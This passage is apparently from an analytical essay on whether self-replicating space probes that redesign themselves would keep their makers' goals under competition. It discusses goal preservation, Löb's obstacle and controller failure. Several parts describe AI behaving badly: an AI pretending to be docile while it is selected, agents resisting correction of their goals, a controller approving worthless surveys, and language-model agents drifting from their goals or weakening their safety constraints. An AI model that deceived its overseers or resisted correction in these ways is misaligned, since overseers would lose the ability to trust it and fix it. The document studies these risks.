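The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), reply that Hendrycks moves between two meanings of natural selection. His conditions are broad enough to include dog breeding, which has made many dogs meek and obedient. The selfishness that Hendrycks predicts comes from *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Under domestication, people control reproduction, and the animals' traits depend on what the breeders want. Those traits can still be dangerous, since some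 breeders want fighting dogs and some armies will want lethal machines.

Competition between companies does not have to make products dangerous either. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries. Airlines that neglect security can lose customers and lawsuits, as Pan Am did after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988. This is a good reply to Hendrycks about products on Earth, but it depends on passengers, regulators and courts, none of which would constrain a probe a thousand light years away.

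They also consider an AI that realises how people are selecting it and pretends to be docile. They answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so selection wouldn't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that the process would count as Darwinian only if selfishness built up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and that they know of no compelling reason to expect this. Harris's model suggests one way it could happen, if evaluators keep making mistakes that reward deceptive designs.

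### Probes beyond their makers' reach

Boudry and Friederich base their case on the work of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Populations can differ in how accurately their members are copied, how smoothly fitness changes as designs change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are only marginally Darwinian, because some spread more than others but they don't mutate. A fleet of probes that copied perfectly and never redesigned itself would be marginal for the same reason.

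The table compares a typical Darwinian population with probes that do redesign themselves, using features that Boudry and Friederich discuss.

| Feature | Typical Darwinian population | Self-redesigning probes out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with some mutation | Perfect |
| New variants | Mostly small and undirected | Designed, and possibly very different from the parent |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From one parent, plus any designs received by radio |
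| Control of reproduction | None | None from the makers |

The traits in the second and third rows make probes less Darwinian, because large leaps and borrowed designs blur the lines of descent along which small advantages build up. But Boudry and Friederich think control over selection matters more than control over variation, and in that respect the probes resemble wild animals. They say that an AI which copies itself without human supervision has "gone feral", and they accept that Hendrycks's warning would then apply if such systems competed.

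Their answer is that an intelligent machine that escaped human control might plan its own evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. This seems to me the weakest part of their argument as applied to probes.

A breeder shapes a whole population by deciding which animals reproduce. A probe can plan its own daughters, but it can't decide how many a rival five light years away will launch. Every design could therefore be carefully planned without anyone choosing which designs fill the galaxy. To prevent this, the lineages would have to police one another or all keep the same fixed core of goals and replication limits.

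Hendrycks is therefore closer to the truth about what would select among distant probes, while Boudry and Friederich are closer about where new variants would come from. Neither side has evidence of how often a designer would create a variant that produces more daughter probes at the expense of its makers' aims. Hendrycks's expectation of rapid change doesn't apply to probes, because he imagines millions or billions of AI generations within a human lifetime, while a single generation of probes could take centuries.

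The comparison with feral animals can also mislead, because a probe has no wild ancestor. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language version of the argument, Boudry (2025) notes that thousands of years of breeding have not removed the instinct for self-preservation from cattle, sheep and pigs. An escaped animal therefore still has that instinct. If a probe's builders never gave it such a drive, a later redesign would have to introduce one. But selfishness in Hendrycks's sense doesn't require a drive, so Variant B already counts as selfish because it cuts its survey to launch more daughters.

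## Economic and strategic arguments about competing colonists

Variant B wins by neglecting its survey. Another design could compete just as hard by postponing the survey until no empty stars remained. The two would behave almost identically during the expansion, but only the second would still have the survey as a goal. Writers on space colonisation disagree about whether competition would change colonists' goals, as it did B's, or only their methods.

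### Hanson's race for empty stars

Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models colonisation as a race. "Seeds" (here, probes) land at "oases" (here, star systems), grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists want different enough things, or change enough, for their behaviour to vary, and that each colony makes its own decisions. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty system, so it goes to whoever arrives first. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that the race has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is in front.

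A colony's resources, R, grow with the time since it landed. It pays a fixed cost, F, for launching equipment and a further cost, C, for each seed, which is higher for faster or tougher seeds. The number it can launch is therefore

N = (R − F) / C

Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy many seeds on the way. If A seeds have to set out for one to arrive, each colony founds an average of

G = N / A

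new ones, as long as their targets are empty. A generation lasts from one landing to the next, including building time, flight time and the time needed to stop. The colonists in front are those who cover the most distance per year while keeping G at 1 or more.

A colony has to divide its resources among further growth, launching equipment, and the number, speed and toughness of its seeds. The model doesn't include surveys, comforts or any other purpose, and a colony that used resources on them would have less left for the race to colonize.

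Hanson's first result is that G at the front is exactly 1. Suppose two probe designs take 500 years to cross 5 light years and lose half their daughters on the way. Design P builds for 500 years and launches four daughters, of which two arrive. Design Q builds for only 250 years and launches two, of which one arrives. After 3,000 years, P's newest generation has eight probes, 15 light years from home. Q's has only one, but it is 20 light years out, and the empty systems there go to Q. (A single line like Q's would probably die out by chance sooner or later, so the comparison needs many of them.)

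The number of daughters is therefore an incomplete measure of a design's success at the frontier. If a design produces more daughters than it needs, a variant that produces fewer but launches them earlier can pull ahead.

Competition also affects how colonists build their seeds. If the danger is the same in every light year, making seeds twice as tough reduces the number needed for one arrival to its square root. If one arrival takes a trillion ordinary seeds, it takes only a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough. Under the same assumption, frontier colonists launch nothing until their colony's growth starts to slow. Hanson's analysis suggests that they then spend nearly all their capital on seeds at about the same time.

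None of these equations contains a mutation rate. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the approach needs enough variety among colonists' "personalities", enough stability in those personalities from parent to offspring, and enough generations. Perfect copying helps with stability, and variety could come from differences between the founding probes or from later redesign. Hanson adds that even one or two founders determined to win at any cost might be enough, given enough generations. He estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that his full set of assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants a million years from now, so he offered the model as a baseline rather than a confident forecast.

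### What the race selects

Selection in the model acts directly on strategies, such as when to launch and how fast to fly. Hanson went further in his 1998 conclusion, arguing that colonists at the front should come to value mainly whatever keeps them there. He therefore predicted that colonists who drop back, finding more and more systems occupied, would hurry after the front instead of settling down. They would leave behind resources that are slow to use, as a wildfire burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Hanson suggested that such a wave might once have passed the Sun and left most of the nearby matter unused because that matter could not support rapid growth.

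That prediction depends on the probes' goals. A probe that races only to survey more stars later would switch to surveying once it had no chance of catching up, while one that values the race for its own sake would keep chasing. The two kinds might be indistinguishable at the front but leave very different regions behind them.

In the Price equation, let z be 1 for a probe whose ultimate goal is to survey and 0 for any other probe. If both kinds behave identically during the race, z doesn't covary with fitness, so the selection term is zero. Selection can then change every detail of how probes travel without changing the share that have this goal. It acts on goals only when they affect behaviour before the race ends.

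### Giving up what one values in order to compete

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways competition might remove what makes life worthwhile. In one, uploaded minds (people running as software) hire specialised modules to handle their arithmetic, conversation and finally decisions, until no conscious being remains. In the other, everyone is conscious but works without pause, because those who make time for music or friendship fall behind. Bostrom argues that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either outcome, though he doesn't predict them.

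He accepts that advanced societies could reduce copying errors to a negligible level, but doesn't think this solves the problem. New variants could still appear when minds combine modules, add abilities or learn, and nobody could foresee all the effects of these changes. Preventing them might take an unchanging society that banned experiments, and even that would fail if some members of the population already cared only about multiplying. However well a probe fleet copies its blueprints, it has the same weakness if it redesigns itself.

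Intelligent competitors might not wait for selection to change them. Bostrom points out that a civilisation that expects to be outcompeted may cut back on what it values in advance. If the A probes work out that B will outnumber them in the 24th cycle, they could build all their daughters as B probes in their next cycle. Almost all the change would come through the transmission term, and the survey would shrink in one generation without any A lineage dying out.

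Bostrom's remedy is a *singleton*, a world order with only one decision-making power at the highest level. His examples include a superintelligent machine and a widely shared moral code that includes provisions for enforcing itself. A singleton could tax designs that only multiply, subsidise the others and ban the most dangerous. A smaller power that tried this would grow more slowly than rivals that didn't, so selection would reappear as competition between powers.

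Distance rules out most of these forms for probes. In Hanson's account, a home system can control its colonists only while it is still growing and inventing, because it can then send richer and better-equipped fleets after anyone who breaks the rules. Once that growth slows, its fleets can no longer catch a fast-moving frontier. The shared code is the form that could travel with the probes, for instance as the same fixed core in every blueprint, with each probe ready to act against neighbours that lack it. Every fleet would have to carry the code, since Bostrom's one-step argument implies that one unrestricted lineage could be enough to start a runaway.

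In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns that attempts to prevent this kind of competition could end in tyranny or stagnation. He still thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of such control.

### Keeping a goal and postponing it

Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, disputes the idea that selection favours selfishness. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend itself as one that wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first agent spent everything on making people happy now, the second would take the rest of the universe, so a sensible altruist competes first and helps people later.

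Christiano gives two reasons why animals don't behave this way. They don't plan far ahead, so they multiply only if they have drives that lead them to do so, and they can't choose what their offspring want. A probe could plan for thousands of years and copy its goals exactly into its daughters. Perfect copying therefore strengthens Christiano's case, but it doesn't show whether goals would also survive redesign.

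Christiano (2019) later named this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He supposes that whatever strategy an AI with the wrong goals might use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. "Stealing" here just means copying a method. A surveying probe could steal B's strategy by building fast now and surveying afterwards.

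The researcher Carl Shulman had applied similar reasoning to space in 2012. He compared "Eudaimonians", who want to create many rich and happy lives, with "Locusts", who only want to expand, and concluded that the two would expand almost equally fast. Eudaimonians can postpone creating these lives until they finish expanding, and until then their probes only have to store the goal as information. A probe already has to carry an enormous amount of engineering and navigation data, so this instruction adds almost nothing to its mass. If the extra data slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would finish a journey of 100,000 light years less than a million kilometres behind its rival.

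The argument requires the race to end. If the race went on forever, even a tiny handicap would eventually decide it, and colonists who postponed a goal until the finish would never carry it out. Bostrom mentions colonists who stay competitive only by keeping their inclinations "perpetually suppressed". Their strategy is the same as the Eudaimonians', except that they can never stop suppressing those inclinations.

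A dormant goal also has nothing to maintain it. Suppose that in each generation one daughter in a thousand loses the goal of doing the postponed survey during redesign, and that no lineage regains it. Even without selection against the goal, the share of probes that still had it would fall to about 61 per cent after 500 generations and about two in a billion after the 20,000 generations in Tipler's estimate. Bostrom makes the general point that equal gains are needed to balance occasional losses of a value.

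### What a mission costs

Some missions can't be postponed. For example, if the builders want to know what each system looked like before anyone mined it, their probes have to survey it on arrival, which uses resources in every generation. Suppose half the probes initially have such a mission and the designs are otherwise the same. The table shows the share of probes that still have the mission if it reduces the number of successful daughters per generation by 1 or 10 per cent.

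| Cost of the mission | Share after 50 generations | Share after 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the race ends | 50% | 50% |
| 1% of growth | 37.7% | 0.65% |
| 10% of growth | 0.5% | about 10⁻²¹% |

With the 1 per cent disadvantage, a population that starts with equal numbers of mission probes and others has a ratio of 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605, after 50 generations, so about 38 per cent of probes still have the mission. The ratio halves about every 69 generations. With the 10 per cent disadvantage, it halves in fewer than seven, and after 500 generations a galaxy with 100 billion probes would almost certainly contain none with the mission.

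A large majority at the start delays the mission's decline. If 99 per cent of the founding probes carry the mission, and each makes 1 per cent fewer copies per generation than a probe without it, their share is still 98 per cent after 50 generations and 39 per cent after 500. If they make 10 per cent fewer copies, their share falls to 34 per cent after only 50 generations. The number of generations matters just as much. Over the 24 generations in Ellery's estimate, a mission that starts with half the fleet keeps a 44 per cent share with the 1 per cent reduction and a 7 per cent share with the 10 per cent reduction.

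The mission probes in this example could keep multiplying while empty systems last, even as their share shrinks. Their numbers are at risk only when they compete with faster designs for the same systems. Bostrom distinguishes extinction from becoming an ever smaller part of a growing whole, though he counts the second as a disaster too, because of what the lost resources could have been used for.

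So Shulman's conclusion and Hanson's can both be right, for different goals. A goal that requires no resources until the end can survive any number of generations of selection, whereas one that reduces growth by even 1 per cent along the way almost disappears from the frontier within 500 generations. Hanson's 2008 paper also allows for an intermediate case, in which a lineage can stay competitive for a long time while occasionally diverting a tiny fraction of resources at systems far behind the front.

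### Patience, risk and scruples

Christiano concludes that "what natural selection selects for is patience", and compares patient colonists to patient investors, who spend less now and end up owning more. Hanson's model gives a similar result. Once the wave of colonisation settles into a steady shape, colonists have unlimited patience for any investment whose returns keep up with the wave's front.

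But an agent's patience depends partly on its goals. A probe that cares about surveys at any time can copy B's strategy without loss, but one that cares about surveys in this century cannot. Christiano expects the impatient kind to die off. In the discussion of his 2019 essay, he suggests that impatience might put people at only a one-time disadvantage against AIs that care more about the long term. A commenter, Wei Dai, replied that even this could forfeit much of the universe's potential value. If an impatient fleet spends half its resources at the start and then races normally, its share against an equal rival drops from a half to a third and stays there. This loss is large, but much less severe than a repeated loss of 1 per cent.

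Selection can also favor some goals over others because they lead to different attitudes to risk. Suppose a cautious design always leaves 2.2 daughters, while a bold one has an equal chance of leaving one or four. If each bold probe's result is independent of the others', the bold population grows by an average factor of 2.5 per generation and outgrows the cautious one. If a single event, such as a burst of radiation, decides the result for the whole population, good and bad generations are equally common in the long run. The bold population then grows by a factor of only 2 per generation, and the cautious design outgrows it. Hanson likewise expects frontier colonists to accept local risks readily and to be warier of risks that strike a whole region. A probe whose goal forbids it to gamble with its daughters can't copy the bold strategy even where that strategy would leave more descendants.

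Carlsmith lists other agents who can't or won't copy the winning strategy. Some refuse to lie or steal, and some would have to cause the suffering they want to prevent. Others spend resources on making sure their successors share their values, while rivals who don't care about that can use those resources elsewhere. Wei Dai adds that people may be unable to copy a strategy too complicated for them to understand.

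Carlsmith considers Locusts the hardest case. He imagines them burning a whole galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. Anyone who wanted to use that galaxy, even to make paperclips, would lose by doing the same. Two fleets with other aims could both gain by agreeing to slow down, but Locusts have no reason to agree because they want to burn the galaxy. If a surveyor fed a system's asteroids into its launchers to keep up with such a rival, it would destroy what it came to survey.

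### Selection for expansionist values

Buhler (2023) generalises Hanson's idea in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, claiming that values encouraging expansion should be more common among those who end up controlling the most resources. He considers this trivially true but is uncertain how strong the effect would be. The main objection he sees is that agents with many different values would all colonise first and pursue their own aims later. He illustrates this with Shulman's comparison, which he finds thought-provoking but open to challenge.

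Buhler separates selection within a civilisation from selection between civilisations. If the founders permanently fix their values early on, selection within the civilisation stops, leaving only selection between civilisations. If they don't, he expects selection within it to matter far more, because there is much more room for it. A fleet whose fixed core never changed would be an example of this early fixing. It would still face competition from faster fleets from elsewhere, but those might be few or very far away.

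In a reply to a reader, Buhler describes how selection might work inside a civilisation that hasn't fixed its values. "Pure grabbers" want to expand, while "safe grabbers" want to expand only if they can do it safely. If the two groups compete separately, the pure grabbers should win. If the safe grabbers join the pure grabbers' project to make it more careful, they slow it down and gradually lose their places in it, except for those who don't press hard for safety. In a probe fleet, the equivalent would be a design team that keeps its safety checks only as long as they cause no delay.

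Buhler gives no estimate of how fast this would happen. One commenter thinks selection between civilisations would be extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak. Another points out that if propulsion is good enough, slightly and extremely expansionist civilisations will both travel at close to the speed of light, so neither can get far ahead. Probes that travel at a twentieth of light speed and spend centuries building daughters are far below that limit, so differences in their values can affect their speed more.

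### Defence and first arrivals

All these calculations assume that competition continues, but it could end in one star system after another if the first probe to settle a system can keep it. Hanson's 2008 paper assumes that it can. Under its assumptions, travel between stars takes so many resources that an invading force would use up more than it could gain, while even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with few. Long-range weapons might destroy a colony, but they wouldn't capture its resources.

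Under that assumption, ownership of a region depends on how common each type was at the front when the wave passed and how often it left behind colonists who meant to stay, so the eventual owners are not simply the fastest travellers. Suppose the mission with a 1 per cent disadvantage is to leave a small permanent station in every system. After 500 generations, probes with this mission make up only 0.65 per cent of the front. If the other probes leave a station in just one system in a hundred, the mission probes still own about 40 per cent of the new stations, and the stations can then spread into the empty systems nearby. Selection at the front works against leaving colonists behind, though Hanson thinks the effect is weak.

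Strong defence would also preserve the early results of the race, when slower designs were still common. This would help slower designs only to a limited extent, because most systems lie far from the start. In a wave that expands evenly in all directions, about half the volume lies in the outermost fifth of the radius. After 500 generations, about half of the systems would have been reached in the last hundred or so, when probes with a 1 per cent disadvantage from their mission made up less than 2 per cent of the front.

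No one knows whether defenders would have the advantage. Carlsmith said in 2025 that people often tell him they are confident of it, and that their confidence surprises him. One reader, commenting on his talk, put the probability at perhaps 80 per cent and estimated that leaving Locusts completely unchecked would therefore lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. That figure is an informed guess, since neither offered a model of combat between star systems.

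The same reader warned of a race to launch first. Such a race would disadvantage builders who want time to think and make it harder to get safeguards in place everywhere. Strong defence makes this worse, since whoever settles a system first keeps it. The effect of a delay depends on how fast technology is improving. At Tipler's cruising speed, a fleet that leaves ten years late starts only half a light year behind, and a modest improvement in its engines could make up that distance on the way to the first star. Once engines stop improving, builders who spend ten years testing a fixed core could lose every system that a less careful rival reaches first.

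## Whether a probe can redesign itself and keep its goals

A fleet that postpones its survey until the race for empty stars is over has to keep the goal of surveying through thousands of redesigns. One proposal is to let probes change anything in their blueprints except their goals. Error correction can protect the text of the goals from copying errors, but a probe might still edit the text deliberately, damage it while changing something else, or come to interpret the same words differently.

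### Judging a redesign by present goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change. He represents goals as a utility function, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is. An agent deciding whether to alter this function has to judge the results by its current function. In the transcript of a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books. The agent would then destroy what it now values, so it has a reason to refuse the change. For the same reason, a probe that values surveys would reject an edit that removed that goal, even if the edit led to more daughters.

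Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored value, so that the agent could satisfy it only by changing it, but he doubts anyone would want to build such an agent. An agent might also delete parts of a very large utility function to save storage. This seems unlikely for probes, whose goals would be a tiny fraction of the data they carry.

The last exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, could matter more. An agent in a conflict may benefit from adopting a goal of retaliation at any cost and showing its opponent that the goal is real. A surveying probe with an aggressive neighbour might therefore give its daughters this goal to protect its surveys. Perfect copying would then preserve the goal long after the neighbour had gone.

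Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when Omohundro's argument holds. At each step, their agent chooses both an action and the utility function it will use from then on. They compare three ways of valuing the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores future events with whatever utility function it will have at the time.
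- An ignorant agent uses its present function, but predicts its future actions as if the edit would not affect them.
- A realistic agent uses its present function and predicts what the edited version of itself would actually do.

Suppose a probe earns 0.8 points out of a possible 1 for each cycle it spends surveying, and each cycle counts nine-tenths as much as the one before. Surveying forever is then worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9), or 8 points. The probe could replace its goal with one that awards the full point every cycle whatever happens, and it would then stop surveying.

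| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 |

The hedonistic probe replaces its goal. The ignorant one expects to go on surveying whether or not it makes the edit, so it might make it by accident. The realistic one expects that if it makes the edit, it will do no surveying after the current cycle, so it keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that a realistic agent that starts with the best possible policy will only change into versions that serve its original goal equally well. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved something similar for agents that edit themselves only when they strictly gain by it.

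The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each edit will do, and Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. The proof also concerns only the agent's own future, so whether it extends to a probe's daughters depends on the probe's goal. A probe has reason to care about its daughters' goals if it wants as many systems surveyed as possible, but not if it only wants to survey the system it is in.

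Realistic agents protect bad goals as carefully as good ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent would resist designers who tried to correct a mistake in its utility function. If a botched redesign produced a daughter probe that valued only replication, the daughter would have the same reasons to preserve that goal as its parent had to preserve the goal of surveying. A lineage could therefore lose the survey goal by accident and then resist attempts to restore it. Goal preservation also makes goals more reliably heritable, which helps selection act on existing differences in goals.

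### Proof before rewriting

Builders could require a probe to prove that a redesign is an improvement before making it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that follows this rule. It runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms (statements it accepts without proof) that describe the hardware, initial software, environment and utility function. It generates possible rewrites and attempted proofs until it proves that making a particular rewrite now will bring more utility than leaving the software alone. The machine then makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

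A system that leaves its software alone keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. A successful proof therefore shows that making the current rewrite is worth more than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the resources available.

To adopt aluminium wiring, a probe of this kind would have to prove that the change would help, using axioms about the local ore, its furnaces and the launch date. If those axioms understate how quickly the new joints crack in the cold, the probe could find a valid proof for a bad design.

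It would also have to ignore any change it couldn't prove was an improvement. The logician Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Limits on time and memory rule out many more proofs. The Darwin and Huxley machines described earlier are also named after Gödel, but they rely on test scores instead of proofs. A lineage that required proof might fall behind one that only tested its designs.

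### The Löb obstacle

Proof is even harder when the successor will also act on proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, forming a repeating pattern like tiles. The most straightforward design fails because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules that is strong enough for arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T can prove S itself. Let S be the false statement 0 = 1. If T could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. T therefore can't prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for every statement S.

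Suppose a parent probe builds a daughter only if it can prove in T that doing so will keep the survey going. The daughter will also use T.

1. The parent can't predict what the daughter will find at the next star or exactly what she will do there.
2. It can prove that she will take an action only if T proves that the action keeps the survey going.
3. To conclude that her action really will keep the survey going, it needs to know that what T proves about such actions is true.
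4. T can't supply that general guarantee, so the parent can't approve the daughter.

The obstacle applies even to a daughter probe with the same blueprint. Perfect copying ensures that it reasons just as its parent does, but the parent can't prove that this reasoning is sound.

The parent could approve a daughter that used a weaker system. Let T₁ be T plus a guarantee that everything T proves is true, and let T₂ add the same guarantee about T₁. A parent using T₁ can trust a daughter using T, a grandparent using T₂ can trust a parent using T₁, and so on. A founder that started 20,000 levels above T would have enough levels for the journey in Tipler's estimate, and storing them would take little memory because each level needs only a number to identify it. But every generation would use up a level, and probes that reached T could not approve any daughters.

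Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, though they considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) reports that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can first prove that their environment has some convenient properties. Soares shows that one kind of cause-and-effect network has these properties. A probe heading for an unexplored system might not be able to prove that its destination has them.

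Another approach uses probability instead of proof. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that a logical inductor has a form of trust in its future beliefs. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 95 per cent, it now gives that statement a probability of at least 95 per cent, even if its earlier probability was low.

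This trust has to hold even for paradoxical sentences such as "my future self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5", which is true if the future self doubts it and false otherwise. The theorem avoids the contradiction by letting the present self know its future probabilities only approximately. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a logical inductor doesn't expect its future beliefs to be wrong, on balance, in any particular direction. But this result only covers a reasoner's trust in itself after further thought. A daughter with a redesigned mind may reason differently, and she could have accurate beliefs without sharing her parent's goals.

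In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) extend the probabilistic approach to actions. Their simplest agent chooses a policy in advance that specifies its response to everything it might observe. It never strictly prefers to edit itself, because a policy without self-editing could produce the same behaviour and therefore the same utility. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already made all its decisions never has to trust a later self.

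An agent that chooses one response at a time does need that trust, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a green button and a red one twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, even though it would earn more by editing itself to press green both times. The proof for this agent has to assume that such cases don't arise. The agent therefore trusts itself only because of an assumption that it believes its own decisions are good, which Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

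Their proofs also assume that success depends only on an agent's outward behaviour, not on how it computes that behaviour. This would often be false for probes. Software that made the same decisions on a lighter computer would save mass, so a probe would have a good reason to rewrite its own mind. These theorems don't establish which rewrites would be safe.

### When the same words refer to something else

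A goal refers to things in an agent's model of the world, so a new model can change the goal's meaning without changing its text. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined objects, it has to work out which states now satisfy the goal.

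De Blanc proposes translating between the models. For each state in the new model, his method finds the probabilities that it corresponds to each state in the old one, chosen so that each model predicts the other's behaviour as closely as possible. He tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. The method matched the old ends to the new ends almost perfectly, and matched the new middle position about equally to the old second and third positions. The translated goal still gave the right-hand end a score of 1 and every other position a score of 0.

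The same translation would have changed a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the new middle position, which the old model didn't contain, would score about 0.5 and so count as half acceptable. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of models and would take too much computation for large ones.

Suppose a fleet's fixed core forbids mining any world that has life. Two probes find moons where mineral surfaces copy their own patterns. One decides that this is life and leaves its moon alone, while the other decides that it isn't and starts mining. If each probe writes its decision into its daughters' blueprint as a definition of life, the two interpretations become heritable. Selection could then favour the narrower definition, because it makes more ore available, even though the rule itself never changes. This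 advantage could not accumulate if every probe decided afresh.

The builders could put definitions in the fixed core too, but the probes would have to apply them to things nobody on Earth had imagined. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that people could write down their values even for familiar situations. It argues that an organism's values come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, so no single utility function can capture them. This is a serious problem if the fixed core is meant to contain all human values, but less serious if it only limits each probe to, say, three daughters. Even then, a probe would have to decide whether a repair robot carrying a copy of the blueprint counts as a daughter.

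### Goal drift in AI agents

Experiments with language models show that behaviour can drift while the goal's text stays the same. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The models then came under pressure from emails and news articles to pursue a competing goal, such as profit, but were never directly told to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget that a model invests in line with its goal without this pressure, minus the share under pressure. If that share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

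All four models drifted from their goals. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit. Telling a model that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other completely reduced drift significantly in every case.

In another version, which resembles a postponed survey, the models first had to pursue a temporary goal, such as making profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to their original goal of reducing emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they drifted from the original goal afterwards. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting. These models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones,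 so their scores are a poor guide to what an advanced probe would do.

The fund managers also had no successors. Agents that modify themselves are more like probes, because later versions keep the changes. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that training on self-generated material can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and that even a harmless-looking change to an agent's workflow can make unsafe results more common. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, adds that an agent's accumulated experience can contain unsafe patterns that override its original constraints.

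Agents also rarely refused to turn unsafe outside software into tools for their own use. A Qwen3 model refused 7.28 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.70 per cent. Instructions to assess safety first raised these rates to 69.0 and 68.5 per cent, so both agents still accepted the software about three times in ten. These tests measure safe conduct rather than loyalty to a long mission, but they show that a series of useful-looking changes can weaken a constraint without anyone intending it.

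### A fixed controller with changing parts

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry, who write about AI safety, argue that no internal controller could contain this kind of damage indefinitely. Their argument is about an AI that maintains and replaces all its own hardware without human help, as a self-replicating probe would.

They regard even a single machine of this kind as a population. Its parts run different software and differ slightly in physical structure, and all of them eventually need replacing. Some variants cause the machine to keep or copy them more often. For example, a new furnace program might make spare parts faster by drawing power that the survey instruments need. The probe could install the program in every furnace because it speeds up production, without detecting its effect on the surveys.

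To prevent this, a controller would have to detect the effects of each change, predict where they lead, compare them with the goals and correct any harm. It can easily correct a flipped digit by checking a reference copy, but newly learned software has no such copy, and its effects depend on the other parts and on surroundings that the controller can only partly model. The controller removes the harmful variants it detects, so the ones it can't detect remain. The controller also needs something to check it, which leads to the same endless series of checkers that von Neumann described. Ellen and Landry conclude that such a machine would gradually come to serve its own maintenance, and that on Earth this would eventually kill everyone.

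Critics reply that the controller itself doesn't have to change. Redundant copies could preserve it and its goals using very few resources, while it directed parts that learn and adapt but can't run or reproduce on their own. Critics also object that the argument would seem to rule out any stable preference except survival. The argument also doesn't establish how fast the process would be. Selection inside a well-run machine might be too weak to have a noticeable effect before the Sun dies. Ellen and Landry expect human extinction within a few hundred years, but they support this partly by extrapolating the growth of energy use and don't calculate the rate of selection.

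The reply is convincing about the controller, since checksums and redundancy can protect a file that never changes. It is less convincing about the other parts, because the controller gets its information about the world from instruments that those parts build and run. If a redesigned instrument produced worthless surveys that looked complete, the controller could keep approving them even with its goals perfectly preserved.

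Ellen and Landry are right that comparison with a reference copy can't catch such a fault. But they haven't shown that harmful variants would spread faster than a competent controller could remove them. With enough variants, some will almost certainly have an advantage, but it could be as small as the one part in a hundred million in Yudkowsky's nanodevice example.

A controller also has no power over other lineages, so its mistakes can spread beyond its control. Suppose each probe considers one harmful redesign, and its controller has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly approving it. A single lineage would then have a 99.8 per cent chance of going 2,000 generations without a mistake, but a fleet of 100 billion probes would still make about 100,000 mistakes.

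Most of those mistakes would probably reduce the number of daughters or leave it unchanged, but the dangerous ones would increase it. To expect fewer than one mistake of any kind across the fleet, controllers would need an error rate below one in 100 billion. Checksums easily keep copying errors below that rate, but nobody has demonstrated a way of judging new designs that comes close to it.

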